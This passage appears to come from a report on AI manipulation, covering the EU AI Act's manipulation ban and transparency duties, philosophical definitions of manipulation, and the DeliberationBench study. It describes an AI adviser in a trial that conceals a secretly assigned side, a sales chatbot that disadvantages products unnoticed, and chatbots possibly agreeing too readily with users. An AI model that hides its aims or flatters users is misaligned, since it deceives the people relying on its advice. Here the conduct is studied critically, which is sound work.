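The European Commission published guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. EPR, a European network of services for people with disabilities, reports that under the guidelines significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines' examples of deceptive techniques include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone.

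The guidelines also do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, according to *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* on the law blog Inside Privacy. Nor do they prohibit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot influences its users in the way that the Act describes, but the ban requires significant harm, and the discomfort of quitting does not qualify. Susser and colleagues would still say that the chatbot manipulates its users, even if the manipulation is justified.

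### The transparency duties in Article 50

Most of Article 50 of the same Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

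The duty to mark output has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. It is unclear whether the exception covers an email assistant that finishes a sentence. Suggesting a few words that the writer accepts looks like help with editing, but if those words supply the writer's opinion, the change may be substantial.

These duties all concern the source of a text. None requires a company to tell users which way its system leans, who pays for its recommendations or how it affects their opinions. Telling people only the source did not make GPT-4o's political messages measurably less persuasive.

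### Three cases

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to systems like those in the experiments. The first column of answers below concerns an autocomplete assistant with a political slant that nobody intended. The second concerns a shop's chatbot that carries a "Sponsored" label and treats other products unfairly in ways that customers miss. The last concerns an AI adviser that argues honestly, but for a side secretly assigned to it by a coin flip. The sources of the definitions do not discuss these systems, so the answers are this report's own applications.

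| Definition or test | Unintended slant in autocomplete | Labelled sales chatbot | Honest adviser with an assigned side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Faulty mental states | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| Publicity test | Does not apply yet | Depends on the description | Fails outside research |
| Broad definition of "subliminal" | No | Yes | Yes |
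| Article 5(1)(a) | Very unlikely | Unlikely for a book | Unlikely |

Susser and Klenk would judge the chatbot and the adviser in nearly opposite ways. The shop's customers can see from the label who is trying to influence them and why, so for Susser the chatbot's influence is hidden only if attaching more warnings to the other books counts as a separate influence. Klenk's judgment doesn't depend on that question, because the chatbot will use whatever produces a sale, whether or not it shows readers why they might enjoy the book.

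The honest adviser conceals its assigned side, which makes its influence hidden. Yet in Anthropic's trial it worked by giving the analysts real reasons for a defensible method, as Klenk requires. His definition covers only reasons for the option that the influencer favours, so an adviser can meet this requirement while staying silent about equally good reasons for the alternative. This seems to be a gap in the definition, because that silence is a large part of what was troubling in the trial. Noggle's account handles the case slightly better, since the analysts may have falsely believed that the adviser had some ground for preferring one method.

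If nobody had assigned the adviser a side and it leaned one way because of its training, nobody would be hiding anything, and it would resemble the autocomplete assistant. No account of manipulation in the table covers that assistant. The hidden-influence view requires somebody to intend to hide the influence, and Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle's account also requires an intention. The assistant doesn't meet Klenk's first condition either, because the vendor may want people to keep using it but has no aim concerning their views on the congestion charge. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests that one could close this gap by asking whether an influence is accidental instead of whether somebody intended it. A lean that appears in thirty-five of forty completions is hardly accidental in this sense, even if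 nobody planned it.

If an audit shows the vendor that its assistant moves people's opinions and the vendor leaves it unchanged, the publicity test applies, because leaving it is a choice the vendor can be asked to defend. The definitions that require an intention are still harder to satisfy, since a vendor may tolerate a side effect without aiming at it.

Article 5(1)(a) would probably apply to none of the three. A disappointing novel is not significant harm, and neither is a half-point shift on an opinion scale about standardised tests. The article would be more likely to apply to a chatbot that steered people into an expensive mortgage, since financial harm counts, but a regulator would still have to show that its technique was manipulative or deceptive. Consumer law is more likely to affect the shop, because it bans misleading sales practices without requiring significant harm.

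### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

Another approach is to judge an influence by whether it moves people's opinions as a fair process would, regardless of whether it is hidden. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the fair process. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. The changes in opinion should reflect what people think after hearing more of the facts and the other side.

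The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 people say how far they supported some of these proposals, talk to one of six AI models, and answer again. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model. The rest talked to it about travel, so the researchers could check whether just using a chatbot or answering twice would change opinions in the same way.

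On average, the discussions changed opinions in a pattern similar to that of the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much better than others. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals recognised some influence, saying that the chatbot had changed their views.

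Deliberation in the polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, but the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71). Opinions as a whole spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations, whereas in the polls they had drawn together, but the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with their users too readily, while a discussion group contains people who disagree. They did not test this explanation.

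They also describe several weaknesses of their standard. No poll is free of bias, because somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. The idea of fair deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. A chatbot might also know something that the citizens did not and move people in a better direction than the poll did, but the test would count this against it.

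The test also relies on a correlation, which does not detect a constant push in one direction. In an invented example, deliberation moves support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot moves it by +1.2, +0.7 and +0.2. The correlation is perfect because each chatbot figure is 0.7 plus half the deliberation figure, but the chatbot raised support for all three proposals, including the one that people liked less after deliberating. Anyone who uses the test to look for slant should therefore also compare the average shifts on each question.

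The test also does little to distinguish between methods of persuasion. A chatbot that frightened people into the opinions that citizens reached by discussion would score well, although Klenk, Noggle and Susser would each have grounds to object. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar results, and they advise companies not to train models to match the polls. Their test can identify political influences worth investigating. It doesn't cover sales chatbots or advice about private quarrels, because citizens' assemblies haven't deliberated on questions such as which novel to buy or whether someone's partner is in the wrong.
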